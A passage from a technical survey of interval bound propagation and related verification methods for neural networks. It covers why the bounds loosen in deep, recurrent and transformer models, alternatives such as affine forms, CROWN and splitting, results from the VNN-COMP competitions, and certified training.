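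Krukowski and colleagues calculate how much the half-width grows under random rotations in $n$ dimensions. Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1, and the new half-width is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ when $n$ is large. For layers of 100 neurons, the half-width grows by a factor of about 8 per layer, so IBP gives a half-width of around 32,000 after five layers. The exact half-width is still about 8, because five rotations in a row amount to a single rotation.

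The theorem omits the word "random", but the result needs it, because a rotation by 90 degrees only swaps the axes and flips a sign, which doesn't widen the bounds. The paper uses rotations because they are a natural starting point for training a deep network. The example also shows that IBP can become exponentially loose without any ReLU.

### Recurrent models

A recurrent model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a stored state at each step. Reading a thousand tokens is like passing through a thousand layers, so bounds that widen even slowly at each step would become useless. Xie and Alanwar examine which of these models IBP can usefully bound over long texts.

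Boxes stay exact over time if each entry of the state follows its own update $h\leftarrow ah+u$, where $a$ is a non-negative factor and $u$ is the new contribution. Mamba and minGRU, two recent designs, have this form. The entries don't mix, so the set of possible states stays aligned with the axes. For example, if $a=\tfrac12$ and $u$ can be anything in $[-1,1]$ at each step, the half-width grows from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. These values are exact because a text in which $u$ is always 1 attains them.

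This exactness takes the intervals for $a$ and $u$ as given. The rest of the network computes them, and IBP can be very loose there. Xie and Alanwar measure this looseness as the ratio of the drop in the bound on the score margin to the drop expected from the gradient. In ordinarily trained models of this type, the ratio was between 508 and 178,000. But lengthening the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 tokens multiplied the median ratio by only 0.69 to 1.06, so the looseness did not build up over the sequence.

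Because the intervals converge, a program can bound the output in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of a passage. With changes of at most $10^{-8}$ in each coordinate of the word vectors, this bound certified 84% to 93.5% of the documents, but only in that limit. A bound that holds for every number of repetitions certified at most 0.5%.

Wrapping occurs in models whose update rotates the state. If one step rotates a pair of entries by an angle $\theta$ and shrinks them by a factor $\lambda$, the box's width is multiplied by $\lambda(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$. At 10 degrees, $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$ is already 1.16. Xie and Alanwar give an example with a 45-degree rotation and $\lambda\approx0.85$, in which each step also adds an uncertain input of size at most $\varepsilon$. The true state stays within $4.7\varepsilon$ of zero forever, because the shrinking outweighs the new inputs.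 But the box grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step, and after 50 steps its half-width is about $22{,}700\varepsilon$.

Rotating a disk gives a disk of the same size, so disks do not have this problem. On two trained models with rotating states, the looseness ratio for boxes was about $5\times10^{65}$ on the documents alone, and the box bounds overflowed on almost every document when 1,024 more tokens were placed in front of it. With disks, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

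The LSTM and the GRU, which are older recurrent designs, control their state with gates that depend on that state. Their boxes can also grow while the true states draw closer together. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the set of reachable states has a diameter proportional to $\varepsilon$. For every $\varepsilon$ above zero, the IBP box settles at a width of at least 0.94, almost half of the full range from −1 to 1, though this takes longer when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

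In trained models, the true states also contracted on the median document, while the interval calculation expanded by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token. Xie and Alanwar changed a single word vector and measured the largest change for which the bound still proved the prediction. This radius was at most 0.012% of its value for the last word when the changed word was 16 tokens from the end, and IBP proved no predictions when the word was 128 or more tokens from the end.

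### Affine forms

The zonotope verifiers described earlier represent each quantity as an affine form, which is a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that lie in $[-1,1]$, so linear operations are exact. If the square's coordinates start as the symbols $s$ and $t$, the eight rotations return exactly $s$ and $t$.

For the network $h_2-h_1$, write the inputs as $p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12s$ and $q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12t$. Then

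$$p+q=1+\tfrac12s+\tfrac12t,\qquad p-q=\tfrac12s-\tfrac12t.$$

The first form lies in $[0,2]$ and is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and $h_2=p+q$. The second lies in $[-1,1]$, where the ReLU has its bend. On that interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ always lies between $\tfrac12a$ and $\tfrac12a+\tfrac12$. We can therefore replace it by the line halfway between them plus a new symbol $e$ for the error:

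$$h_1=\tfrac12(p-q)+\tfrac14+\tfrac14e=\tfrac14+\tfrac14s-\tfrac14t+\tfrac14e.$$

Subtracting gives

$$h_2-h_1=\tfrac34+\tfrac14s+\tfrac34t-\tfrac14e.$$

The absolute coefficients sum to 1.25, so the output lies in $[-0.5,2]$. This removes half of the error in the IBP bound.

The output bound depends on the choice of line. Krukowski and colleagues recommend a flatter one. Here its slope is $\tfrac14$, which tightens the range for $h_1$ on its own from $[-0.5,1]$ to $[-0.25,1]$. But it also gives the new error symbol a larger coefficient, and this error can't cancel because no other term contains that symbol. The output bound becomes $[-0.75,2]$.

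Computation time grows with the number of symbols. A linear layer processes the constant and the coefficients of every symbol, so with $m$ symbols it takes about $m+1$ times as long as in an ordinary forward pass. An image with 784 pixels starts with 784 symbols, and every neuron whose interval extends to both sides of zero adds one. Programs can save time by merging symbols, but this loses some accuracy. In Xie and Alanwar's gated models, with a limit of 2,048 symbols, the radius stayed above a tenth of its initial value on most documents for up to 128 tokens in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM.

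Krukowski and colleagues compared affine forms with IBP on image classifiers, using inputs close to the border between two classes. They took the range of outputs from 1,000 random points in each box as a lower limit on the exact width. IBP soon gave bounds of 0 and 1 on the class probabilities, which hold for any probability. On their medium and large networks for handwritten digits, the affine bounds came close to the sampled ranges, and the exact range lies between the two. They also tried doubletons, which store the linear part and the accumulated errors in separate coordinate systems. Doubletons gave almost the same bounds but took far longer, and on colour images they were too slow even for the smallest convolutional network.

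### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the best-known form of linear relaxation, avoids new symbols. It bounds each neuron between two lines and works backwards from the output to the inputs. If a neuron's linear part $a$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, then

$$\alpha a\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}(a-l)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To bound $h_2-h_1$ from below, we need the upper line for $h_1$, because $h_1$ enters with a minus sign. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$ this is $h_1\le\tfrac12(p-q)+\tfrac12$. Since $h_2=p+q$, substitution gives

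$$h_2-h_1\ \ge\ (p+q)-\tfrac12(p-q)-\tfrac12\ =\ \tfrac12p+\tfrac32q-\tfrac12.$$

The sign rule puts the minimum at $p=q=0$, where the value is −0.5. The inequality $h_1\ge\alpha(p-q)$ gives the upper bound $(1-\alpha)p+(1+\alpha)q$, which is at most 2 for every $\alpha$. The resulting interval is again $[-0.5,2]$.

The refinement α-CROWN tightens bounds by adjusting the slopes $\alpha$, but it cannot help here because the lower end depends only on the upper line. Replacing that line with the limit $h_1\le p$, which holds because $q$ is never negative, gives $h_2-h_1\ge(p+q)-p=q\ge0$, and the lower bound of 0 is exact. The limit $h_1\le p$ is part of the exact description of the neuron over a box. The number of limits in such a description can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so CROWN uses only one upper line per neuron.

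CROWN also needs the interval $[l,u]$ for every hidden neuron, which it computes by working backwards from each hidden layer in turn. For $L$ fully connected layers of $n$ neurons, the computation grows in proportion to $L^2n^3$, compared with $Ln^2$ for IBP. CROWN-IBP reduces the computation by taking the hidden intervals from IBP and working backwards only from the output.

On gated recurrent models, IBP and CROWN-IBP, which both take that shortcut, certified no documents when Xie and Alanwar changed a word 64 tokens from the end. Full CROWN certified a radius at least a tenth as large as the last word's on every document, but each bound took 160 to 181 seconds to compute.

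### Splitting

Splitting reduces looseness by shrinking the boxes. Suppose we cut the range of $p$ into $n$ equal pieces and run IBP on each. On the piece from $i/n$ to $(i+1)/n$, $h_2$ is at least $i/n$ and $h_1$ is at most $(i+1)/n$, so the difference is at least $-1/n$. The upper end is still 2. Proving that the output never falls below −0.01 takes 100 passes, and this method cannot prove that the output is never negative, however many pieces we use. Running CROWN on the pieces gives $-1/(n+1)$, so the −0.01 proof takes 99 pieces instead of 100.

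Splitting on the sign of $p-q$ works better. The network is linear in each case, as in the earlier derivation of its exact range, so bounding the cases separately gives $[0,2]$.

| Method | Bound on $h_2-h_1$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | $[-1,2]$ | about two forward passes |
| Affine forms | $[-0.5,2]$ | grows with the number of symbols |
| Linear relaxation | $[-0.5,2]$ | a backward calculation from every layer |
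| IBP on $n$ pieces of $p$ | $[-1/n,2]$ | $n$ times IBP |
| Split on the sign of $p-q$ | $[0,2]$ | two linear bounds |

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or neurons a verifier splits. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the cases that the current bounds do not settle.

*Clip-and-Verify* reduces the number of cases further by reusing failed bounds. CROWN's lower limit in the example, $\tfrac12p+\tfrac32q-\tfrac12$, proves that the output is non-negative wherever this expression is non-negative. That leaves only inputs with $\tfrac12p+\tfrac32q\le\tfrac12$, all of which have $q\le\tfrac13$. Running CROWN on the smaller box, with $q$ in $[0,\tfrac13]$, gives a lower end of −0.25. Another round cuts $q$ to $[0,\tfrac17]$ and gives −0.125. Each round halves the remaining error and requires computing only one more bound, whereas halving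 the error by cutting $p$ doubles the number of pieces each time.

The method can shrink the box in this way or apply the constraint directly to the bounds of hidden neurons, which is tighter but takes more work. Either way, it can avoid recomputing all the bounds, which can take 10 seconds per case in a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Updating the stored linear limits for a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds in the same network. On one set of control problems, the tighter version reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million.

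### How far current verifiers get

The annual competition for neural network verifiers tests these methods on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. By July 2026 the field had grown to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, an input set, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The main track had 3,373 problems:

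| Tool | Main method for proofs | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation with splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | several bounds with splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | linear relaxation, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | IBP with splitting of inputs | 254 | 0 |

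The best tool solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck solved nearly as many, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN suggests that splitting accounts for many of the proofs. Splitting does not account for the whole difference between the two tools, since SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. Agate's result is weaker evidence about IBP because the tool was an early version and a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

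The 94% also depends on the choice of problems. The participants vote on the benchmarks, and almost a third of the problems concern the same sentence classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues also list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, SobolBox, reported 204 properties as proved using sampling and optimisation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound.

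Verifiers still run out of time on some problems from harder image classifiers. For a new benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The networks had undergone certified training, which is meant to make such proofs easier, but 2,994 problems remained undecided. For one wide network, 14.3% of the problems were undecided.

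*Clip-and-Verify*, which is part of α,β-CROWN, leaves a similar gap on networks without certified training. On one adversarially trained classifier of colour photographs, it verified 51.5% of the test images, while at most 65% could be robust. The corresponding figures were 65.5% and 84% on a benchmark with 100 image classes, and 61% and 100% for small vision transformers.

Verification can also be slow when the input has few dimensions. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large region of states. Without clipping, the verifier had not finished when it reached the three-day limit. With the tighter version of clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after examining 1.1 billion cases.

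### Errors that compound in a transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they tried to prove how accurate a transformer is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Proving a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, so they looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work.

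The models solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A 64-by-64 table of attention scores, the product of four matrices, determines what they attend to. One simple pattern, in which the score rises with the number, accounts for almost all of the table. Gross and colleagues keep such simple patterns exactly and need to bound what remains.

In the model they studied most closely, two entries in the same row of this remainder differ by less than 1.85. Finding that out requires multiplying the four matrices. Methods that do less multiplication give looser bounds:

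| Method | Bound on the largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply everything, then use the largest stretching factor of the product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 |
| Carry absolute values through the matrices one by one | 97 |
| Multiply the root-sum-square sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The bound of 97 comes from almost the same calculation as IBP on a linear network and is loose for the same reason. Positive and negative terms in the product largely cancel, but the calculation takes absolute values at each matrix, so it adds the terms' magnitudes instead.

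Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". The four remaining matrices look like random noise. When they replaced the entries with random ones of similar sizes, the largest difference in the product was about 1.31, so chance cancellation is enough to keep the difference small. But a proof has to cover the worst way the errors could combine. They found no short argument that rules out that case without multiplying the matrices, and they suspect that none exists for many networks.

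Treating quantities as independent can lower the accuracy a proof guarantees. A proof that checks combinations of up to three different numbers needs about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof, with $2^{21}$ operations, guarantees 70.2%, or 31.6% if it also bounds the attention error matrix by matrix. On models this small, bounding the error this way saves practically no computation. It would save much only with a larger vocabulary.

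Some of the looseness was avoidable. The proofs often require the minimum of a sum $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, and minimising the two terms separately allows a different $y$ in each, which is the dependency problem again. Suppose $f$ is $k(y)$ and $g$ is $-k(y)$, each to within 0.1, and $k$ ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is never below −0.2, but the separate minima can add up to −10.2. Gross and colleagues average $f$ over $x$, then subtract this average from $f$ and add it to $g$ before minimising each term. This makes the bound in the example at worst −0.4. Without this step, their guarantee would have fallen from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

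The step works because $f$ depends mostly on $y$, a regularity that a proof can use. The noise in the attention matrices has no similar regularity. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a heuristic estimate of how such errors typically combine, but the result would no longer be a guaranteed bound.

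## Networks trained to have tight interval bounds

Verifiers can tighten their bounds by keeping more of the dependence between neurons, but this takes more computation. Alternatively, training the network with a penalty on wide interval bounds can produce weights for which IBP is nearly exact. Certifying such a network takes little computation, but the network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

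### The tightness ratio

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP bound. A tightness of 1 means the IBP bound is exact, and a value near 0 means it is very loose.

Suppose a network has two linear layers and inputs $x$ and $y$ in $[-1,1]$. The first layer computes $h_1=2x+y$ and $h_2=x-y$, and the second computes $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$. IBP gives $[-3,3]$ for $h_1$ and $[-2,2]$ for $h_2$, so it gives $[-5,5]$ for both outputs. The outputs simplify to $3x$ and $x+2y$, which both have the exact range $[-3,3]$. The tightness is therefore 0.6 for each output.

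In matrix form, the weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the two radii come from

$$|W_2W_1|=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad |W_2||W_1|=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding up each row gives the exact radius of 3 on the left and the IBP radius of 5 on the right.

Each entry of $W_2W_1$ is the sum of the effects of all paths from one input to one output. There is one path through each hidden neuron, and its effect is the product of its two weights. For example, $y$ reaches the output $h_1+h_2$ along two paths with effects 1 and −1, which cancel in the network's output but not in its IBP bounds. For two linear layers, IBP is therefore exact on every box if and only if no input is connected to an output by two paths whose effects have opposite signs.

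Non-negative weights meet this condition. They also make IBP exact in a ReLU network of any depth, because no output can decrease when an input increases. IBP's bounds are therefore the network's outputs at the lowest and highest corners of the input box. But in such a network, a brighter pixel can't lower the score of any class.

Bounds can be exact when some weights are negative, but only for certain patterns of signs. Suppose that all weights are non-zero, that brightening pixel A raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog", and that brightening pixel B raises the score for "cat". If IBP is exact, brightening B must also lower the score for "dog". This is because four paths run through each hidden neuron from A and B to the two scores, and the product of their effects is positive, since it contains each weight twice. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, the signs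 in one row and one column of $W_2W_1$ determine all the others, so only 19 of the 100 signs are free.

The exact range of a large ReLU network is usually infeasible to compute, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness on a box so small that no neuron switches on or off inside it. The network is linear there, so the same formula applies. On a small digit classifier, they compared this local value with the true tightness, computed by an exact solver. The error was at most 0.5% for boxes up to the size used in training, and 2.2% for boxes twice as large.

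### Tightness before training

Training starts from random weights, for which IBP is very loose. In two linear layers with $n$ hidden neurons between them, each input is connected to each output by $n$ paths, and positive and negative effects are equally likely. The sum of the effects typically grows like $\sqrt n$, but the sum of their absolute values grows like $n$. For normally distributed weights with mean zero, Mao and colleagues derive the ratio of the average widths:

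$$\tau(n)=\frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac n2\big)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This is 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500.

Tightness falls much faster with depth. For $L$ linear layers it is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, where $n$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the bound is on average more than 5,000 times as wide as the exact range. Starting from smaller weights doesn't help, because it shrinks the exact range and the IBP bound by the same factor. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, tightness is about $\sqrt2$ times as high, because only about half of the neurons are active.

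### Training on the worst case

IBP training puts the interval bounds into the training loss. For each training example, a program does the following:

1. Put a box around the input, in which each value may change by up to $\varepsilon$.
2. Use IBP to bound the score of every class on this box.
3. Form the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others.
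4. Compute the loss twice, from the ordinary scores and from the worst-case scores.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two losses.

The loss increases when the correct class's score falls or another score rises, so the loss on the worst-case scores is at least as large as the loss on any input in the box. With $\ell$ for the loss, $z$ for the ordinary scores and $\hat z$ for the worst-case scores, Gowal and colleagues minimise

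$$\kappa\,\ell(z)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z).$$

Suppose the correct class has a score of 3 with bounds $[2,4]$, and the only other class has a score of 2 with bounds $[1,3]$. The usual loss for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the other class's score minus the correct one's. The ordinary scores give $d=-1$ and a loss of 0.31. In the worst case, the correct class scores 2 and the other scores 3, so $d=1$ and the loss is 1.31. With $\kappa=\tfrac12$, the mixed loss is 0.81. Training can reduce it by separating the scores or narrowing the intervals.

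Gowal and colleagues start with $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which is ordinary training. They then gradually lower $\kappa$ to $\tfrac12$ and increase $\varepsilon$ to its final size. They found that the box had to grow gradually. This is probably because a full-size box would produce enormous worst-case losses in a randomly initialised network.

### Results from 2018

The method clearly beat the best earlier certified networks on several benchmarks. The table shows certified accuracy. It gives the permitted change per pixel as a fraction of the range from black to white. The last column uses only the IBP bounds, and the column before it uses an exact solver with a time limit.

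| Data | Permitted change | Best earlier network | IBP-trained, exact solver | IBP-trained, IBP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% | 97.08% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% | 31.56% |

The exact solver usually certified only a few more images than IBP, so training had made the bounds tight enough for the task. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, where IBP alone certified 44.12% of images and the solver 50.02%. This was also the only comparison in which an earlier method, by Wong and co-authors, beat IBP training.

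Gowal and colleagues also used IBP to train a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.13% for changes of up to 1/255, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Its ordinary accuracy was 16%, while the same architecture reached 51% after ordinary training.

Much of IBP's appeal was its speed. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and co-authors.

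### How training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues prove a limited version of the claim that IBP training tightens the bounds. Their theorem concerns linear networks in which every input–output pair has the same tightness. It also requires that changing the weights affects the exact widths proportionally much less than the IBP widths. Under these conditions, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box never lowers the tightness.

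They measured a much larger effect than the theorem guarantees. They compared five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training uses no bounds, and COLT uses bounds tighter than IBP's. IBP-R adds only a weak penalty on IBP bounds. SABR searches for a damaging input and applies IBP to a small box around it, so its training loss is not a sound bound for the full box.

| Training | Permitted change | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
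|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
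| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both sizes, the tighter networks have lower ordinary accuracy. For small changes, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033. A stronger verifier than IBP computed the certified accuracies, so a network doesn't need tight IBP bounds to do well in this table. For changes of up to 8/255, however, the two networks with the tightest bounds also have the highest certified accuracy.

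SABR allows a more direct test, because its small box can range in size from the full region (IBP training) to a single point (adversarial training). On a seven-layer network with input changes of up to 2/255, shrinking the box to about 40% of its full size improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, while tightness fell below 0.5. Full IBP training had evidently tightened the bounds more than was useful.

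The theory also suggests using wide networks. Suppose a linear layer compresses images into 100 numbers and another layer reconstructs them. If the images vary in only 100 directions, the reconstruction can be perfect. But with many pixels and randomly oriented directions, the exact output bounds for a box around an image are on average about 8 times as wide as the box, and the IBP bounds are about 64 times as wide. A wider middle layer can avoid this growth, and one as wide as the input can copy every pixel unchanged.

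In experiments on CIFAR-10, making the network wider kept increasing the share of training images that IBP certified, while making it deeper helped only up to seven layers. Mao and colleagues write that doubling or quadrupling the width improved certified accuracy on test images in every setting, but in their results it fell from 34.17% to 33.98% for IBP training on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The gains in the other settings were mostly below one percentage point.

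### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds were worse for training, even though they are closer to the true worst-case loss. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds, using each method for both training and certification. To measure tightness, they applied all five methods to one ordinarily trained digit classifier and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A larger area means tighter bounds.

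| Bounds | Area on an ordinary network | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The method hBox uses plain intervals for neurons that could be either on or off and keeps exact linear relations for the rest. Its bounds are provably tighter than IBP's, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. The best possible network for hBox therefore has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for IBP. The lower result means training with hBox did not find such a network.

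Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss, one of which is continuity. For example, a network might output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, where $w$ is a weight being trained. For $w$ near zero, the true minimum output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or the line $x+w$, whichever fits more closely overall. For $w\le0$ it uses zero, which gives the exact bound of 1. As soon as $w$ is positive, it switches to $x+w$ and the bound drops to $w$, which is almost 0, while the IBP bound stays at 1. Training relies on the slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump.

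The other property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all first-layer weights move along a straight line, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear. CROWN and DeepZ also use the slope $u/(u-l)$ for each uncertain neuron. Because $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights, the CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can grow with every layer. For three linear layers with 100 neurons each, Jovanović and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such ratios can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

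To test the effect of jumps more directly, they loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a constant $\omega$ on each side before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by varying amounts up to $\omega$, which made the bounds tighter but introduced jumps. With $\omega=2$, the first version, which is continuous, reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from discontinuity. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps, and to 11.3%, about as good as guessing, with a thousand times as many. The versions with jumps were about equally tight, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that discontinuity can harm training.

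The two properties do not fully explain the results. CROWN-IBP has both faults, yet it did better than hBox and DeepZ on CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each property contributes. They also tried to fix the existing methods, but removing one fault often loosened the bounds or introduced another fault, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

Their experiments used large permitted changes, and later results suggest that the puzzle depends on this. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, COLT's certified accuracy is 9.4 points higher than that of IBP training for changes of up to 2/255, but 4.3 points lower for changes of up to 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found a similar pattern for a version of CROWN-IBP that mixes its loss with the IBP loss. After careful tuning, it reached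 a certified accuracy of 60.9% for the smaller changes, compared with 56.0% for IBP. It did best on the smaller changes when the CROWN-IBP loss kept a substantial weight until the end of training, but for the larger changes that loss had to be phased out almost completely. Tighter bounds can therefore be useful in training when the permitted changes are small.

### What networks with tight bounds can compute

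Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist, so poor training results do not mean that such networks are impossible. As Hwang and colleagues describe the theorem, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a network whose IBP bounds on every box in the set are within $\delta$ of both ends of the function's exact range on that box. The theorem does not provide a way to find this network by training, and the construction needs very large weights or intermediate values.

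*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that IBP is limited even for three points on a line. Suppose a network's output must be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. The midpoints between neighbours are −1 and 1, so the output can be required to keep the same sign within any radius below 1 of each point. For every ReLU network, there is some radius below 1 for which IBP cannot prove that the signs are correct.

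The proof uses the fact that such a network must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, because it is continuous and its output changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two inputs, the IBP bound for some interval strictly between them contains that output. So the IBP bound for some interval inside $(-1,1)$ contains 0. This interval lies within some radius less than 1 of the middle point, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive for that radius.

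The limit is compatible with the existence theorem because it concerns all radii below 1 at once. The simple network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has the right signs, but on $[-r,r]$ IBP gives a lower bound of $1-2r$, which is positive only for $r$ below 0.5. The network

$$1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.9)$$

does better because it is flat between −0.9 and 0.9. IBP proves the signs at all three points for every radius below 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 10 with 100 raises the limit to 0.995. For any fixed radius below 1 there is a network that works, but closer radii need steeper slopes, and no single network works for all of them.

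A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the inputs are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the network must output exactly 1 and −1 at alternating points. For any radius $\alpha$ with $0<\alpha\le1$, IBP cannot prove the signs around all the points if there are $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more of them. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many. The network needs more neurons each time its output changes direction, and a neuron that switches on while moving left or right along the row stays on for all later points that way. IBP adds up the absolute slopes of all active neurons, so the bound gets looser towards at least one end of the row, until it contains 0.

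Mirman and colleagues construct one-hidden-layer networks that classify any number of such points correctly for every radius below 1, so the limit comes from IBP and not from the networks. They also cite a proof by Wang and co-authors that two hidden layers are enough for the existence theorem, so adding a second hidden layer avoids the problem for any fixed radius below 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but difficulties in training are a more plausible explanation. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain the low accuracy, because it applies only when the safe regions come arbitrarily close to each other. The theorem for one hidden layer doesn't apply to the deeper networks used in practice.

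Hwang and colleagues prove that the three-point limit does not apply to networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. For any target function on numbers between −1 and 1, rounded to the available floating-point numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds have exactly the right endpoints on every box. This holds for most common activations, and even for an activation that returns its input unchanged, because rounding makes the additions and multiplications non-linear. The argument for the limit needs radii arbitrarily close to 1, and it fails here because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers, so there is a largest radius below 1.

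### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Despite these existence results, certified networks still make many more mistakes than ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues give the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 as over 99% for ordinary networks and less than 63% for provably robust ones. The second figure predates the results below and counts only correct predictions that are also proved safe.

Current methods lessen this drawback by using IBP for only part of the training loss. MTL-IBP, for example, adds a weighted IBP loss to the loss from adversarial training. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, first trains a teacher network adversarially, without bounds. It then trains a student network with the same architecture to match the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered image, even when the student receives an attacked version. The student's training loss also includes an IBP loss with a small weight.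 Melis and colleagues show that, for a fixed attacked image, matching the teacher is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

A comparison of the two networks shows the cost of certification:

| Data | Permitted change | Teacher, ordinary | Student, ordinary | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
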